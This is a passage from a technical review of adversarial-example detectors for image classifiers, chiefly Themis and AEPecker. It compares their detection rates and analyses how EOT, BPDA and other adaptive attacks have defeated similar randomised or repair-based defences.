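| CIFAR-10, ResNet-32 | SVM | 2.8% | 99.6% | 99.7% | 99.7% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-32 | AdaBoost | 0.8% | 99.0% | 99.2% | 98.9% |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | SVM | 3.2% | 97.6% | 98.1% | 98.5% |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | AdaBoost | 1.4% | 98.4% | 98.5% | 98.9% |

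Separate detectors trained on DeepFool did about as well on CIFAR-10. For the Carlini-Wagner network, the SVM caught 99.1% with a false positive rate of 0.4%, and AdaBoost caught 98.1% at 0.2%. For ResNet-32, the SVM caught 99.5% at 4.0%, and AdaBoost caught 99.6% at 1.6%.

Published results for NIC, the detector that AEPecker was also compared with, cover two of the same networks. NIC detected 96% of Carlini-Wagner L2 examples on both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, with false positive rates of 4.2% and 14.6% respectively. It detected 91% of DeepFool examples on CIFAR-10, with a false positive rate of 4.2%. Themis does much better in all three cases, and its lower false positive rate on ImageNet is probably the most useful improvement.

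A median filter is a harder baseline to beat. It needs no masks, no training on adversarial examples and only one extra run of the network. Xu and colleagues built a detector from a 2 × 2 median filter alone, with a threshold aimed at no more than 5% false positives. On CIFAR-10, it caught 97.9% of Carlini-Wagner L2 examples that targeted the next class and all of those that targeted the least likely class. Those attacks were also more confident than the ones in Themis's tests. The target network was a DenseNet, so the numbers are not directly comparable, but the main advantage of erase-and-restore on this attack is that it raises fewer false alarms.

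The two methods differ more clearly on DeepFool, where the median-filter detector caught only 71.7% of examples. The fixed threshold may be the reason. Xu and colleagues required the two lists of probabilities to differ by a total of 1.13, but an example close to a tie can change its label with a much smaller difference. In the example, the ship's probability rises from 0.40 to 0.63, which gives a total difference of only 0.46 between the lists. A trained classifier can learn to flag such small reversals.

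Themis's accuracy requires more running time, since each image needs eleven inpaintings and twelve runs of the target network. On CIFAR-10, using three copies instead of eleven changed the detection rates by at most half a percentage point and raised the false positive rates by at most 0.8 points. On ImageNet, however, it raised AdaBoost's false positive rate from 1.4% to 6.6%. Zuo and Zeng attribute this increase to PCA, which can't produce ten components from four score lists.

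### Near-ties and transfer

The detector may not rely much on the restored copies on CIFAR-10, where adding more of them has little effect. Its feature vector begins with the ten class scores of the input itself. An attack at κ = 0 leaves those scores close to a tie, and at κ = 1.0 the target class has a probability of at most 0.73, whereas most normal CIFAR-10 images aren't near a tie. A classifier could therefore catch many of these attacks from those ten scores alone. Training on only those scores would have shown how much the copies contribute, but the 2020 version doesn't report such a test.

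The ImageNet results are better evidence for erase-and-restore. PCA normally subtracts the mean, which turns twelve identical outputs into zeros whether the predictions are confident or nearly tied. If it does so here, the detector has to rely on differences between the outputs, and it still catches more than 98% of the attacks.

Zuo and Zeng also tested whether a detector trained on one target network works on another. An SVM trained on attacks against the Carlini-Wagner network caught every attack against ResNet-32, and one trained on attacks against ResNet-32 caught at least 99.8% of those against the Carlini-Wagner network. AdaBoost caught between 97.9% and 99.8%. A detector trained only on Carlini-Wagner attacks against the Carlini-Wagner network also caught 97.1% of DeepFool attacks against ResNet-32 and 96.2% of those against the Carlini-Wagner network.

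They conclude that the detector doesn't depend on the target network and has little risk of overfitting. This is plausible, but as with AEPecker, the transfer results don't include false positive rates. The SVM trained on the Carlini-Wagner network caught slightly more ResNet-32 attacks than the SVM trained on ResNet-32 itself, perhaps only because it flags more images of every kind. DeepFool and the Carlini-Wagner attack both stop near the decision boundary, so transfer between them is weak evidence of transfer to attacks that go further.

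### Why κ = 1.0 is a low ceiling

Zuo and Zeng never tested Themis above κ = 1.0. Sharma and Chen started their attacks on feature squeezing at κ = 10 because Xu and colleagues had already tested it at that value. With the next class as the target, as in Themis's tests, the Carlini-Wagner L2 attack never evaded feature squeezing on CIFAR-10 at κ = 10, but its success rate was 51% at κ = 30, 98% at κ = 50 and 100% at κ = 70.

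The linear example shows what a Themis failure would look like, but these values don't show where it would occur, because scales differ between networks. The table gives the disagreement as a single number, the total difference used in feature squeezing, for an image with an original margin of 9, two competing classes and a tenth of the pixels erased.

| κ | Wrong class's probability on the input | After restoration, at the average margin | Total difference |
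| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.29 | 0.42 |
| 0.4 | 0.60 | 0.37 | 0.46 |
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.50 | 0.46 |
| 2 | 0.88 | 0.71 | 0.34 |
| 5 | 0.993 | 0.973 | 0.04 |
| 10 | 0.99995 | 0.9997 | 0.0005 |

As κ increases, the difference between the predictions for the adversarial example and its restored copies first grows slightly, because the wrong prediction becomes more confident. It then falls sharply once the copies stop returning to the right class. At κ = 10, the adversarial example gives twelve confident and almost identical predictions, like a normal image. The measured detection rates on ImageNet also rose slightly with κ, from 97.6% to 98.5% for the SVM, which is consistent with the initial increase. Steady results from κ = 0 to 1.0 don't imply similar results at κ = 10.

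### The adaptive test

Zuo and Zeng tested Themis against an attacker who knows about it, adapting the method that He and colleagues used in 2017 on the rounding step of feature squeezing. They ran the Carlini-Wagner attack at κ = 0 and checked after every step whether the current image evaded the detector. If the search failed, they restarted it from a random state. They used 500 CIFAR-10 images and an SVM detector that had caught every oblivious attack.

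In the 2020 version, the attack found an example that evaded detection for 3.4% of the images (17) after 50 restarts and 4.0% (20) after 100. A hundred restarts took about 300 seconds per image. The 2021 version allowed up to 150 restarts, and 4.2% of the images evaded detection. Zuo and Zeng compare this with the 100% that He and colleagues reached against feature squeezing, and they take the slow growth in the evasion rate as a sign that more effort would hardly help the attacker.

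More restarts would probably let the attack evade the detector on few additional images. If every image had the same chance on every restart, the second 50 restarts would have added about 16 images, but they added three. Most images therefore have almost no chance under this search, however often it restarts. A good reason for this is that the quantity the attack minimises doesn't include the detector. At κ = 0, that quantity doesn't reward going past a tie between the class scores, so each restart ends just across the boundary, where erase-and-restore works best. An intermediate image evades the detector only if it happens to overshoot the boundary during the search.

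Zuo and Zeng kept κ at 0 because they expected a higher value to add a constraint and make evasion harder. A higher κ does require a larger change, but the Carlini-Wagner attack does not limit the size of the change, and the resulting example survives more masks. Setting κ to 0 therefore favours Themis most, although they thought it favoured the attacker.

The comparison with feature squeezing has the same flaw as AEPecker's, because He and colleagues guided their attack with gradients through the median-filtered copy. On CIFAR-10, every attack on the complete detector succeeded, with an average L2 size of 0.601. The final images scored as more normal than unaltered ones, because squeezing changed their predictions by 0.168 on average, compared with 0.225 for unaltered images.

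The equivalent attack on Themis would minimise

‖δ‖² + c · [f(x + δ) + (1/k) Σ f(g(x + δ, Mᵢ))],

where f is the Carlini-Wagner loss with κ well above zero, g(x, M) is the image after erasing and restoring with mask M, and M₁ to Mₖ are random masks that the attacker redraws at every step. The first loss term makes the network give the wrong label to the input, and the sum makes it give the same wrong label to the restored copies. If all twelve outputs agree confidently, the feature vector resembles that of a normal image from the wrong class. The attacker might not need gradients through the SVM at all, although they would be available, since a radial basis function is smooth.

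An earlier case also gave reason to distrust a low success rate from the designers' own attack. High-confidence examples defeated the nearest-neighbour detector in 2018, although its designers' adaptive attack had a 0% success rate even with no limit on the size of the perturbation. Athalye and colleagues found that gradient descent was failing to minimise the detector's score because the nearest neighbours changed as the attack altered the image. Themis's adaptive test had no size limit either, so the first explanation to consider for its low success rate is also that the search got stuck.

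### 7.7 × 10¹⁴⁰ masks

Zuo and Zeng ruled out a gradient attack on Themis for two reasons. Themis erases about 100 of 1,024 pixels, which allows around 7.7 × 10¹⁴⁰ different masks, so they argued that nobody could calculate the expected effect of the transformation, as EOT requires. They also wrote that nobody knew how to apply BPDA to a defence that is both random and non-differentiable. They contrasted Themis with an earlier detector that rotates and shifts the image. That detector had only 45 possible transformations, and adaptive attacks reduced its detection rate to 70%.

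The number of masks is right, but it doesn't limit expectation over transformation (EOT). As Athalye and colleagues described when they introduced it, EOT samples a few transformations at each step and averages their gradients, so it never has to list them all. Similarly, a random poll of 1,000 people is nearly as accurate for a large country as for a city, because the error depends on the sample size and how much people differ, and hardly at all on the population size.

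We can estimate how much Themis's masks differ for an attacker by assuming that the classifier is linear and that an erased pixel has no influence on the restored image. Each pixel's derivative is then its full weight in 90% of the masks and zero in the rest. The gradient from a single random mask points within about 18 degrees of the average gradient over all masks. Averaging ten masks reduces the angle to 6 degrees, and averaging thirty reduces it to 3.5. These angles are the same whether there are 45 possible masks or 10¹⁴⁰. In a real network, the gradient also changes from one restored image to the next, so the attacker may need more samples, but the number needed still doesn't depend on how many masks are possible.

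*Stochastic Security* (2020) reports that attackers also commonly use ten to thirty samples. Athalye and colleagues found that ten samples gave useful gradients against a defence that randomly switches off parts of the network. With ten masks, each step of the attack on Themis would need eleven gradients instead of the usual one, which is slower, but a single graphics card could easily handle it.

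The theory of random gradient methods points the same way. *Demystifying the Adversarial Robustness of Random Transformation Defenses* (2022) cites a result for smooth, convex problems in which the error after T steps is of the order of

1/T + σ/√T,

where σ² is a bound on the variance of the gradient estimates. Neural networks aren't convex, so the formula is only a guide. It does identify what slows an attacker down, which is transformations that produce widely different gradients. A mask that leaves 90% of a dense perturbation in place produces fairly similar ones.

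Athalye and colleagues had answered the second objection in 2018, before the first version of Themis appeared. They combined BPDA and EOT to attack Guo and colleagues' pixel dropping, which was also random and hard to differentiate. Dropping a random half of the pixels in a 299 × 299 image allows about 10²⁶⁹⁰⁰ masks, but the attack still reduced accuracy to zero.

Themis should be easier to differentiate than AEPecker. Once the attacker has drawn a mask, the filling is equally easy to differentiate in both. Zuo and Zeng point out that Telea's filling method solves an equation whose solution isn't smooth everywhere, but that solution is the distance of each missing pixel from the edge of its hole, which depends on the mask and not on the brightness of the image. AEPecker's mask depends on the image, so it can change abruptly as the attacker adjusts a pixel. Themis avoids these jumps because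 its masks don't depend on the image.

Randomness helps the defender somewhat. In the linear model, a secret mask raises the extra distance the attacker needs from about 5% to about 11%. Randomness also makes an attack's success harder to establish, since an image that evades one set of masks may fail on the next. *Stochastic Security* recommends judging a random defence by its average output and counting an attack as successful only after enough draws to estimate that average well. By that standard, some of the 21 evading images might not count. Still, random defences have generally performed poorly. Tramèr and colleagues concluded from one of their case studies that adding randomness rarely helps unless a defence has a principled reason to rely on it.

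### Sparse, regional and physical attacks

Zuo and Zeng name several kinds of attack that Themis may not handle. An attacker could change very few pixels, so that most masks miss them. They answer that such an attack needs large changes, which AEPecker can find, and they combined the two systems into a detector that flags an image if either part does. The 2021 version gives these results:

| Images | Share flagged, with an SVM in Themis | Share flagged, with AdaBoost in Themis |
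| --- | --- | --- |
| Normal (false positives) | 3.4% | 1.5% |
| Carlini-Wagner L0 | 98.8% | 98.8% |
| JSMA | 99.6% | 99.6% |
| Carlini-Wagner L2 | 97.2% | 96.4% |
| DeepFool | 98.0% | 97.2% |

The detection rates are the same as in the 2020 version, which had higher false positive rates of 4.5% and 2.6%. The hybrid's results are also hard to reconcile with those for the separate systems. A detector that raises an alarm whenever either part does must catch at least as many attacks, and raise at least as many false alarms, as each part alone. Yet the hybrid caught fewer Carlini-Wagner L2 examples on CIFAR-10 than Themis alone, which caught at least 98.9%, and had a lower false positive rate than AEPecker alone, which had a rate of 2.0% when trained on both L0 attacks. The hybrid must therefore use differently trained parts or different test images, so the table doesn't show the effect of combining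 the two systems.

An informed attacker may not find the combination much harder to fool. He and colleagues had combined three detectors in this way on CIFAR-10 and attacked all three at once, targeting whichever gave the strongest alarm. The attack always succeeded, with an average L2 perturbation of 0.18, compared with 0.11 when there was no detector. Those three detectors were more alike than Themis and AEPecker, since examples made to fool one often fooled another. An attack on the hybrid would have to avoid extreme pixels and survive random erasure. Changing a moderate number of pixels by a moderate amount might do both, and Zuo and Zeng suggest that trade-off as a direction for new attacks.

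An attacker could also confine an L2 attack to a region that the defender doesn't know about. Zuo and Zeng note that existing attacks of this kind choose predictable regions, which a detector could exploit, and they leave arbitrary regions as an open question. Under the linear model, this gives the attacker only a modest advantage. In an 8 × 8 region of a CIFAR-10 image, a Themis mask erases about 6 of the 64 pixels on average and usually between 2 and 11. The attack loses a tenth of its effect on average, the same as one spread over the whole image. The loss varies more from mask to mask, but much of that variation averages out over eleven masks.

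Zuo and Zeng leave physical attacks, which put a printed patch or sticker in front of a camera, to future work. These attacks are likely to be much harder for Themis to detect. The attacker can change the pixels in a patch by any amount, and so has no reason to stop near the decision boundary. Inpainting would also help to preserve the patch. In a patch of 50 × 50 pixels, a random mask erases about 250 of the 2,500. Nearly all of those have other patch pixels as their closest neighbours, so Telea's method would fill most of the gaps with the patch's own colours.

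## 2019 to 2022: attacks on similar defences, and what they imply for AEPecker and Themis

Nobody appears to have published an independent attack on AEPecker or Themis. The best available evidence of how they would fare against an informed attacker comes from attacks on several defences that work in similar ways. Four of these defences are among the thirteen that Tramèr and colleagues defeated in February 2020, a month after the first version of Themis appeared. ME-Net drops random pixels and rebuilds the image. The robust sparse Fourier transform repairs L0 changes. Two detectors, *The Odds are Odd* and *Turning a Weakness into a Strength*, check how the classifier's output reacts to small changes in the image.

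### ME-Net: dropped pixels and a low-rank image

*ME-Net* treats an image as a low-rank matrix. A matrix has rank 1 if every row is a multiple of one row, rank 2 if every row is a mixture of two rows, and so on. Low rank makes missing values predictable. If the first row of a rank-1 matrix is (0.2, 0.4) and the second is (0.3, ?), the missing value must be 0.6. Photographs are only approximately low-rank, but Yang and colleagues found that fewer than five rank-1 patterns captured 90% of the energy (the sum of the squared values) in the vast majority of CIFAR-10 images.

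The defence places the three colour channels in one matrix X, drops random pixels, and looks for the matrix M̂ that solves

minimise ‖M̂‖\* subject to M̂ᵢⱼ ≈ Xᵢⱼ at every kept position.

The nuclear norm ‖M̂‖\* adds up the strengths of the patterns in the matrix, so minimising it favours an image built from few patterns. This method uses the whole image to fill a gap, whereas Telea's uses nearby pixels. Yang and colleagues also trained the classifier on rebuilt images, with ten random masks for each training image. In one setting, their defence drops a tenth of the pixels on average when classifying an image, the same share as Themis.

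ME-Net did very well against attackers who couldn't see inside it. Yang and colleagues ran PGD on a separately trained copy of the network and tried the resulting CIFAR-10 images on the original. ME-Net labelled 91.8% of them correctly, compared with 7.6% for an ordinary network. Against the boundary attack, which uses only the labels the system returns, ME-Net scored 87.4% and the ordinary network 3.5%.

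To simulate attackers with full knowledge, Yang and colleagues used BPDA to get past ME-Net's rebuilding step. Tramèr and colleagues added EOT, averaging the gradient over 40 random masks at each step. This reduced ME-Net's accuracy from 35% to 15% when every value could change by up to 8/255. The accuracy of a version trained on adversarial examples fell from 50% to 32%.

ME-Net therefore kept some accuracy, but adversarial training probably accounts for most of the 32%. *Demystifying the Adversarial Robustness of Random Transformation Defenses* (Sitawarin, Golan-Strieb and Wagner) reports 45.3% accuracy for a standard adversarially trained network on CIFAR-10 under the same perturbation limit. The comparison is rough because the networks and attacks differ, but it gives no sign that dropping and rebuilding pixels added any protection.

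### Why 40 masks are enough

Like Themis, ME-Net has an astronomical number of possible masks, but 40 per step were enough to cut its accuracy by more than half.

Averaging the network's output over every possible mask gives

F(x) = E[f(g(x, M))],

where g(x, M) is the image rebuilt under mask M. As *Stochastic Security* points out, F is a deterministic classifier, even though each run of the defence is random. The attacker wants the gradient of F, which is the average of the gradients for the individual masks. Let σ² be the average squared distance between one mask's gradient and this overall average. If the attacker averages k independent masks, the expected squared error is

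σ²/k.

This formula does not depend on N, the number of possible masks. N matters only if the attacker never draws the same mask twice, which multiplies the squared error by (N − k)/(N − 1). For ten draws, this factor is 0.80 with the 45 transformations of the rotation detector that Zuo and Zeng contrast with Themis, and effectively 1 with Themis's 7.7 × 10¹⁴⁰ masks. The larger number of masks therefore increases the typical error by only 12%, which the attacker can offset by drawing 13 masks instead of 10.

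A defender gains more from a large σ, which means that the gradient's direction varies widely between masks. In the linear model, a mask that drops half of the pixels gives a gradient 45 degrees away from the average, and a step along it makes 71% of the progress of a step along the exact gradient. Averaging the gradients from 40 such masks reduces the angle to 9 degrees and raises the progress to about 99%.

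For a real network, the attacker can estimate σ by drawing a few dozen masks and comparing the gradients, then use that estimate to work out how many samples the attack needs.

### The robust sparse Fourier transform

AEPecker is closely related to the robust sparse Fourier transform of Bafna, Murtagh and Vyas, which also tries to undo L0 changes. The transform expresses the image as a sum of wave patterns and rebuilds it from those with the largest coefficients. Most of a photograph's energy is in a few patterns, while the energy of a single altered pixel is spread thinly over nearly all of them, so discarding the weak patterns removes most of the alteration.

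Tramèr and colleagues attacked the transform and the classifier together. Their attack needed a median of 14.8 changed pixels, compared with 15 for an undefended model, so the defence did not force an informed attacker to change more pixels. In Zuo and colleagues' comparison, the same defence had repaired almost three quarters of the oblivious attacker's images.

A tiny change to one pixel can abruptly alter which coefficients are kept, replacing one pattern with another. But once that choice is fixed, the rebuilt image is a linear function of the pixels, so gradients pass through it. AEPecker's repair step has the same structure.

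The Fourier defence lacks AEPecker's rule about extreme values, which may force an attacker to alter more pixels. The figure of 14.8 therefore doesn't predict how many pixels an attacker would have to alter to defeat AEPecker. It does show that a defence can have a high repair rate on ready-made examples and still provide no protection.

### Detecting instability with noise

*The Odds are Odd*, a 2019 detector by Roth, Kilcher and Hofmann, resembles Themis more closely. It adds random noise to an image and measures how the logits shift. If the network labels the image y, the detector computes for every other class z

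shift(z) = E[(Z_z − Z_y)(x + η) − (Z_z − Z_y)(x)],

where η is the noise and Z_z is the logit of class z. The shift is positive if noise helps class z catch up with the predicted class. The detector knows the usual shifts for normal images and flags an image if one of its shifts is unusually large.

Suppose that "truck" scores 3 higher than "ship" on an altered picture of a ship, but only 1 higher on average once the detector adds noise. The shift toward "ship" is 2. If the same shift averages 0.2 for normal pictures of trucks, with a standard deviation of 0.3, the altered picture's shift is six standard deviations above that average.

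Raising the attack's confidence may not evade this detector, since a large lead can come with a large shift. Tramèr and colleagues instead took a normal image from another class and searched for a small perturbation that made the network's logits on the attacked image match those on the normal image. They used EOT to make the match also hold under noise, and the detection rate fell to 0%.

The detector could not distinguish such images because it uses only their logits. If an altered ship and a real truck produce the same logits, both with and without noise, the detector gives the same result for both, whatever its thresholds.

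### A search between two failures

*Turning a Weakness into a Strength*, by Hu and colleagues (2019), proposes a defence meant to stop attackers from passing a stability test by pushing an example deep into the wrong class. It requires a normal image to pass two tests. Random noise must leave the network's output nearly unchanged, and a gradient attack must be able to change the label within a few steps. Normal images usually pass the second test because ordinary networks are so easy to attack that almost every normal image is close to some decision boundary. An adversarial example that barely crosses the boundary fails the noise test, while one classified with very high confidence can fail the gradient test because it takes too many steps to move it out of its class.

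Writing both conditions and the wrong label into one loss gives the attacker several goals that pull against each other. Tramèr and colleagues avoided this by making a high-confidence example x′ first and then searching along the straight line between it and the original:

x(α) = (1 − α)x + αx′.

At α = 0 this is the original image, and at α = 1 it is the high-confidence example. An intermediate α may give an image that has the wrong label but is neither more nor less stable than a normal one.

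In the linear model, suppose the wrong class trails by 9 on the original image and leads by 40 on x′, so its lead at α is 49α − 9. Suppose the two tests together accept leads between 6 and 14. The search starts at α = 0.5, where the lead is 15.5. That is too stable, so the search moves back toward the original, to α = 0.25. The lead there is 3.25, which is too fragile, so the search moves forward to α = 0.375, where the lead is 9.4 and the image passes both tests. The search uses only the detector's verdicts, so the attacker doesn't need gradients through the detector.

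Themis has no rule against excessive stability, although its trained classifier might learn one if normal images rarely produce twelve near-certain outputs. An attacker could use the same search to adjust for such a rule.

### Randomness that the attacker can ignore

These results do not show how much the randomness contributed. In *On the Limitations of Stochastic Pre-processing Defenses* (2022), Gao, Shumailov and colleagues repeated several of the successful attacks without EOT. They drew one random transformation per step instead of averaging over many, and adjusted the number and size of the steps.

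| Defence | Gradients with averaging | Success | Gradients without averaging | Success |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Guo and colleagues' image transformations | 30,000 | 100% | 1,000 | 99.0% |
| Random resizing and padding | 30,000 | 100% | 200 | 100% |
| Randomly switching off parts of the network | 5,000 | 100% | 500 | 100% |
| *The Odds are Odd* | 4,000 | 100% | 4,000 | 96.1% |

In an attack of hundreds of small steps, each step follows a slightly wrong gradient, but the errors point in different directions and mostly cancel over time, much as they would if the gradients were averaged at each step. For three of the four defences, the simpler attack without averaging needed at most a tenth as many gradients as the attack with it. Gao and colleagues still recommend averaging for a thorough test, and it helps once a defence is random enough.

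They also gave a theoretical reason to expect little protection from randomness. A defended network must still recognise normal images after the random transformation, so its designers usually retrain it on transformed images. This makes the network nearly invariant to the transformation, so the transformation hardly affects its output and can't do much to protect it.

Gao and colleagues proved this trade-off for a simple case with one-dimensional inputs. The two classes are centred on −1 and +1, each with variance 1, and the classifier uses the sign of the input. The defence adds random noise with mean +1, which shifts inputs to the right on average. Their formulas give the following percentages for noise with variance 1 and an attacker who can move an input by 0.5.

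| Classifier | Right without attack | Right with and without attack | Share of right answers that survive |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No defence | 84.1% | 69.1% | 82.2% |
| Random noise added | 71.1% | 60.9% | 85.7% |
| Noise added, boundary moved to compensate | 76.0% | 63.8% | 83.9% |
| The same, with a majority vote over many draws | 84.1% | 69.1% | 82.2% |

Gao and colleagues measure robustness by the last column, which rises when the defence adds noise and falls again as the classifier adjusts. With enough votes, robustness returns to its original level. The middle column shows that, in this example, noise never increases the number of inputs that the classifier gets right under attack. The share of correct answers that survive the attack rises only because the noise has already caused errors on many of the inputs where an attack could have changed the answer.

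They found the same pattern in real networks. They applied up to six random transformations from a defence called BaRT (Barrage of Random Transforms) to ImageNette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet. Fine-tuning the network on transformed images raised its accuracy on normal images above 90%, but also raised the attack's success rate to nearly 100%.

This argument applies to defences that classify the transformed image, and only partly to Themis. Themis works only if the network's output is stable for normal images but unstable for adversarial ones. Gao and colleagues suggest that future defences look for randomness that affects only adversarial inputs, and Themis fits that description for the minimal attacks in its tests. The attacks on ME-Net and *The Odds are Odd* show why this may not stay true. An attacker who averages over the random draws is searching for adversarial inputs that the randomness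 doesn't affect.

### When randomness does raise the cost

Sitawarin and colleagues found that most of the apparent robustness of BaRT, a random defence, came from poor gradients in the attack. BaRT's designers had tested it with BPDA, the standard attack, using small neural networks to approximate the transformations. Sitawarin and colleagues kept only the transformations with exact derivatives so that they could measure how good these approximations were. On ImageNette, BaRT's accuracy under attack was 65.3% with the approximating networks, 41.3% when the attack treated each transformation as if it did nothing, and 26.1% with exact gradients.

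They then built the strongest defence of this type that they could, using automated search to tune a pool of 33 transformations. It labelled 89.0% of normal ImageNette images correctly. With changes of up to 16/255 per value, the usual EOT attack reduced its accuracy to 70.8%, and an improved attack reduced it to 6.3%.

The improved attack made three changes. It averaged the logits over the random draws before computing the loss, and used the wrong class's lead over the correct class as the loss, which made the gradient vary less from draw to draw. It gave more weight to gradients that pass through the ResNet's skip connections and less to those that pass through its main layers. It also combined several kinds of momentum, so that each step partly followed the direction of earlier ones. Momentum had the largest effect. Without it, accuracy stayed at 51%, while momentum without the other two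 changes lowered accuracy to 23%, though slowly.

The defence still slowed the attack. PGD usually gets close to its best result on an ordinary network within ten steps, but here the attack needed more than a thousand to level off. On CIFAR-10, with changes of up to 8/255, the improved attack left the defended network with 29.9% accuracy. Adding adversarial training to the defence raised that to 41.3%, below the 45.3% that adversarial training achieved without random transformations.

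AutoAttack, a standard package of four attacks, failed in the same study, leaving accuracy on ImageNette at 85.5%. Sitawarin and colleagues explain that it usually stops as soon as an image fools the network once. Against a random defence, this produces images that succeed by chance on one random draw and fail on the next. This bears directly on Themis because Zuo and Zeng's adaptive test had a similar weakness, since it too relied on images that succeeded by chance.

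Some designers tried to make such gradients as poor as possible. Qiu, Zeng and colleagues (2020) noted in *Mitigating Advanced Adversarial Attacks with More Advanced Gradient Obfuscation Techniques* that BPDA in its simplest form assumes the processed image stays close to the input. They therefore dropped and shifted pixels at random, so that the processed image differs a lot from the input but keeps its label, and combined this with compression that has no useful gradient. They report that an attack using 10,000 rounds of BPDA and EOT succeeded less than 7% of the time.

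That number may reflect the choice of stand-in more than the strength of the defence. If the defence moves a pixel two places to the right, an attacker who treats it as unmoved will adjust the wrong pixel. But once the random draw is known, moving or dropping a pixel is a linear operation with exact derivatives, and only the compression needs a stand-in. Themis lacks even this much protection, because its restored images are supposed to look like the input, which violates the condition that Qiu and colleagues consider necessary to stop BPDA.

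Randomness helps most clearly against attackers who can only submit images and see the answers. Gao and colleagues accept that random processing makes it hard for such an attacker to find reliable adversarial examples with few queries, although a patient one may work out what the processing is and simulate it. *ME-Net*'s strong results against attackers without access to the model's internals are consistent with this. *Exploring Non-additive Randomness on ViT against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* (2023) also fits, reporting 92.6% robust accuracy against query-based attacks for a randomised image classifier, with accuracy on normal images unchanged at 81.4%. (The first figure presumably counts only images that the network had labelled correctly.) Themis could therefore give some protection to a service that hides its model and limits queries, but Zuo and Zeng take on the harder task of stopping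 an attacker who knows every detail of the detector.

Very strong noise can slow down a fully informed attacker too. Gao and colleagues tested networks adapted to Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 on the 0–1 brightness scale. A targeted attack with 1,000 gradients succeeded 40.3% of the time with averaging and 34.8% without it. This noise changes pixels far more than Themis's inpainting does.

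### What an attack on Themis has to achieve

Themis examines the network's outputs for the input and eleven restored copies. A successful attack must make the network give the input a wrong label and give the restored copies the same label under nearly any masks Themis might draw. The twelve outputs together must also look like those for a normal image from the wrong class, with the usual confidence and small disagreements.

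Each of the successful attacks met some of the conditions on this list. The attack on ME-Net found images whose wrong labels survive random erasure and rebuilding. The attack on *The Odds are Odd* produced images whose outputs under random disturbance match a normal image's. The line search against Hu and colleagues' detector adjusted an example that the classifier had labelled too confidently for it to look normal. In 2017, He and colleagues met all three conditions at once against feature squeezing, which compares an image with filtered copies, but its filters were not random.

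The linear model gives a rough estimate of how much larger the perturbation must be to beat the defence. Suppose an image has an original margin of 9, and the attacker wants the wrong class to lead by 9 on the restored copies, as the true class would in a normal image. If a tenth of the pixels are erased, the attack has to shift the margin by 20, because restoration undoes 2 of that and overcoming the original lead takes another 9. The perturbation is then 2.2 times as long as the smallest one that reaches the boundary. For the CIFAR-10 network with an average minimum of 0.17, that is an L2 size of about 0.38, or 1.7 brightness steps per value. The size measured for feature squeezing was larger, at 0.601, but still under three steps per value. Nobody has measured the size needed for Themis.

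### Where the analogy could fail

Tramèr and colleagues themselves warn against treating an earlier attack as a template for the next defence. *On Trace of PGD-Like Adversarial Attacks* (2022), for instance, reports that a detector based on a different signal remained effective against their line search. A direct attack on that detector would have taken about 4.1 hours per CIFAR-10 image, and the paper leaves open whether some other attack would do better. The case against AEPecker and Themis is an argument from similar cases, so its strength depends on how closely they resemble the defences already attacked.

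The most obvious difference is how the perturbation's size is measured. The attack on ME-Net limited the L∞ size to 8/255. On a CIFAR-10 image this allows an L2 size of up to 1.74, ten times the average of a minimal Carlini-Wagner attack. Themis might therefore hold up against an informed attacker who has to stay extremely close to the original image, but an attacker seems to have little reason to accept such a limit when 8/255 is already hard to notice. Athalye and colleagues' 2018 attack on Guo and colleagues' pixel dropping also counts against this argument for Themis, since it limited the L2 size and used changes of only 1.3 brightness steps per value. For AEPecker, the sparse Fourier result already concerns the L0 size.

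A trained detector is harder to reason about than a fixed test. *Adversarial Sample Detection Through Neural Network Transport Dynamics* (2023) describes an attack on two detectors that treats "detected" as an extra class, much as Carlini and Wagner did. The attack got only 16.5% of previously detected examples past the paper's own detector and 25.7% past an older one. Fooling the network and the detector at once proved difficult. A detector's designers ran these tests, so the results are only a lower limit on what an attacker can do, but they show that such an attack isn't guaranteed to succeed.

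This objection is weak for Themis, because its trained classifier receives only twelve lists of class scores, not the image. If those lists match a normal image's, the classifier must label the input normal, however it was trained. Most of its signal also appears to be simple disagreement between the lists. Zuo and Zeng measured this disagreement with a single number, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is zero when two lists of probabilities are identical and grows as they differ. With the best threshold, this number alone detected 96.1% of Carlini-Wagner L2 examples on ImageNet at a false positive rate of 0.0%. An attack that makes the lists agree would remove that signal.

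The objection is stronger for AEPecker. Its Siamese network compares the image with the repaired copy, so matching the logits of a normal image would not be enough to evade it. The attacker also has to find pixel changes that don't trigger whatever features the network has learned to detect. Carlini and Wagner evaded detectors that take the image as direct input in 2017, but their attacks minimised the L2 size of the perturbation. An L0 attacker can change fewer pixels, and it is unknown how many more they would need to change to evade AEPecker's detector.

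Unlike added noise, erasure also removes part of the perturbation, which could help Themis. In the linear model, if an attack gives the wrong class a lead of 9, erasing and restoring pixels reduces that lead by 1.8 on average, and the attacker can't avoid this by spreading the perturbation differently. Normal images lose nothing on average. If restoration error has a standard deviation of 0.5, averaging over eleven copies reduces that to 0.15, so a drop of 1.8 in the logits would be easy to see.

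The drop almost disappears when softmax converts the logits to probabilities, with the wrong class's probability falling only from 0.9999 to 0.9993. Zuo and Zeng analyse the disagreement using probabilities, and a version of Themis that compared logits might be harder to deceive. An attacker could still evade it on a real network, where, unlike in the linear model, logits need not fall in proportion to the amount of perturbation removed. None of the four attacks tested this against a detector that both erases pixels and compares logits.

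The last important difference is the inpainting method, which seems to favour the attacker. Total variation minimisation and matrix estimation both solve an optimisation problem for every image, and attackers got past them with crude approximations. Telea's method is easier to differentiate than either. Better restoration doesn't make the gradients harder to compute, though it does help catch oblivious attacks. When Zuo and Zeng replaced Telea's method with a 3 × 3 median filter on CIFAR-10, the AUC fell from 99.5% to 91.6% for the SVM detector and from 99.9% to 93.7% for the AdaBoost detector.

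The lack of a published attack on either system is weak evidence that they are secure, since few researchers have time to test every defence and peer review doesn't reliably catch a faulty test. Carlini (2024), in *(yet another) Broken Adversarial Example Defense at IEEE S&P 2024*, describes a defence that a leading security conference accepted even though the evaluation code contained a bug. Changing one line of the code reduced the defence's accuracy to 0%.

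## Few-pixel attacks since 2019: limited amplitude, clusters and fixed budgets

AEPecker relies on the fact that few-pixel attacks tend to give the altered pixels extreme values and scatter them across the image. Some attacks published since 2019 avoid these patterns by limiting the size of each change or by grouping the changes. The strongest attacks without such limits still set most of the pixels they alter to the minimum or maximum brightness.

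### CornerSearch

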